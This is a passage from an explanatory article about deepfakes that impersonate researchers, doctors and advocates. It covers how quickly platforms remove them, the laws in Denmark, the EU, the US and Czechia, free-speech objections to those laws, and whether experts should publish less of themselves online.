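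Viewers who trust a face but don't know the person also have little to compare a copy with. The fake Marquis spoke with a Parisian accent, which many people in Quebec would notice. Doctors there also can't legally sell products directly. At least one buyer missed or ignored both signs.

Convincing copies used to be expensive to make, so only very well-known people were worth copying. A copy now takes minutes, so a forger can profit from imitating an expert with a small but trusting audience, such as patients with one disease or supporters of one cause. Researchers and advocates may therefore be targets even if they consider themselves too obscure.

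### Getting a fake taken down

Removal seems to go faster for people who can reach someone at the platform. Loeb contacted YouTube's representatives directly, and YouTube closed one of the Spanish channels shortly after Maldita.es reported it. Mearsheimer's office needed months to get fakes removed, and Taylor-Robinson needed six weeks. These few cases all attracted press attention, so the typical wait for an unknown researcher could be longer. Canada still has no clear way for doctors to have fakes removed, according to *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026).

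YouTube's likeness matching should save work for an office like Mearsheimer's. The small number of removals so far is weak evidence of how useful it would be to doctors, because many early users were entertainers and other video makers.

Spotify went further in August 2026 and banned podcasts that imitate real people, according to Český rozhlas' *Spotify zakazuje AI klony hlasů v podcastech a zavádí odznaky pravosti* (2026). It also extended its green verification badges to podcasts. A badge helps listeners find a researcher's real podcast, but small podcasts without one may also be genuine.

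### What the laws cover

The four measures people mention most often have very different purposes, and only two directly address fake lectures that impersonate people without their consent.

| Measure | Who benefits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark's likeness law, proposed in 2025 | Anyone whose appearance or voice someone realistically imitates | Satire and parody |
| EU AI Act, labelling duty | Viewers, who learn that a clip is artificial | Any right of the copied person to refuse or remove a copy |
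| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People shown in intimate images without their consent | Fake lectures, advertisements and voice messages |
| US NO FAKES bill | Anyone whose voice or likeness someone copies, and their heirs | News, commentary, satire and parody |

Denmark's government proposed to treat a person's appearance and voice somewhat like a copyrighted work. People could demand the removal of a realistic imitation they hadn't agreed to, and the right would last until 50 years after their death. The government originally planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026, so anyone hoping to use it would need to check which version applies. A Danish right would be hard to enforce against an anonymous seller on another continent.

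Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, but private use is exempt. The Act doesn't require the consent of the person shown, so a correctly labelled fake of a scientist can comply with it. Experience on YouTube suggests that many uploaders will ignore the requirement. YouTube already requires a label on realistic AI-generated content, but only six of the 15 Spanish channels used it, and not on every video. The label appears briefly at the start of the video and in the description, so viewers may miss it, and it can disappear when somebody reposts the clip elsewhere.

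The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or AI-generated. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law matters especially to women in public life, but it wouldn't have helped Grygar, Marquis or Mearsheimer, because the fakes of them weren't intimate images.

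The NO FAKES bill would help them more, at least against American platforms. It would give everyone the right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness, and platforms that ignored a valid removal request could be liable for damages. Senators reintroduced the bill in April 2025. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

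A 2025 amendment to Czech criminal law, Act No. 270/2025, created offences that cover the misuse of deepfakes. Prosecutors previously had to rely on older offences. *Criminal liability for the use of deepfake technology* (2026) argues that such rules are needed but that the new ones could lead to excessive punishment.

Fake medical advertisements may already break laws against fraud and misleading advertising, so another ban won't necessarily stop them. Fenwick McKelvey, a communications professor at Concordia University in Montreal, sees two problems: holding platforms responsible for content they seem unwilling or unable to remove, and holding anyone responsible for false material from abroad. A law protecting people's likenesses helps mainly with the first problem, because platforms are easier to find than the people who make the fakes.

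### Free-speech objections

Critics of the NO FAKES bill, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, fear that it would lead platforms to delete lawful speech. A platform could face damages for keeping a prohibited replica online but would risk very little by removing a legitimate parody. It would therefore have reason to grant most removal requests, including those from politicians who dislike how a satirist has portrayed them.

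Supporters reply that the bill exempts parody, satire, news and commentary, and penalises people who knowingly file false claims. These safeguards help people who can afford a lawyer to argue that an exemption applies. A student whose video is challenged may just accept its removal. It is also hard to prove that a claimant knew a claim was false, especially in a borderline case.

Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act object that 48 hours is too short to examine a complaint and that the law doesn't give uploaders a way to contest one. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was. The law's defenders answer that sexual images spread too fast for a court to act in time. That speed is a strong reason for a short deadline, but not for denying uploaders a way to get a lawful video restored.

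The Thunberg video is a difficult case for any of these rules because it began as satire, which most of them would permit, and deceived people only after others shared it without the context. A permanent label within the picture would have preserved the joke for most viewers and made the deception much harder, so labels are a reasonable answer to satire. A fake video of a doctor recommending a bogus cancer treatment, however, has almost no value as speech, and a label wouldn't make the treatment safe. A law limited to commercial endorsements would avoid most of the free-speech problem, but it wouldn't cover fakes that express political opinions, like the fakes of Mearsheimer.

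### Whether to publish less

Half a minute of clean speech is enough to make a good copy of a voice, so publishing less protects people who have published almost nothing. For someone who already has twenty talks online, another adds almost no risk, and a new audience may still benefit from it.

The cases above show that avoiding publicity offers little protection once some footage exists. Marquis doesn't use social media, but he often spoke to the press during the pandemic. Footage from one event in 2017 was enough to copy both Taylor-Robinson and Selbie. Fraudsters also used the face of the British television doctor Michael Mosley after his death in 2024. If the forger did work from old recordings of Grygar, an astronomer who had stopped appearing in public 15 years ago would have been just as easy to copy.

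If doctors stop making videos to avoid being cloned, people who search for advice about diabetes will find fewer genuine videos among the fakes. Advocates who withdraw from public view may lose supporters, and researchers may lose invitations, students or funding. A smaller public record also makes a fake harder to disprove, because journalists have fewer genuine statements to compare it with.

Mearsheimer and Sachs chose to publish more. Mearsheimer said he planned to open his own YouTube channel, and Sachs has announced one, so that viewers know where to find genuine videos. The owner of a channel can also report imitations of it, an option Lukáš Grygar found in YouTube's form but couldn't use. A channel won't stop YouTube from recommending fakes to people who have never heard of the real one, and there is no good evidence yet that it reduces the number of fakes. Running one also takes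 time that a small organisation may not have.

An activist who works under a pseudonym, or whose government persecutes opponents, risks much more than a fake advertisement and may want to avoid being filmed altogether. Other speakers can limit what they publish without giving up their public work. Home videos, voice notes and recordings of relatives add little to a researcher's public argument, but they can show a forger how the person sounds when relaxed, which formal lectures can't, and can contain enough of a relative's voice to clone it.
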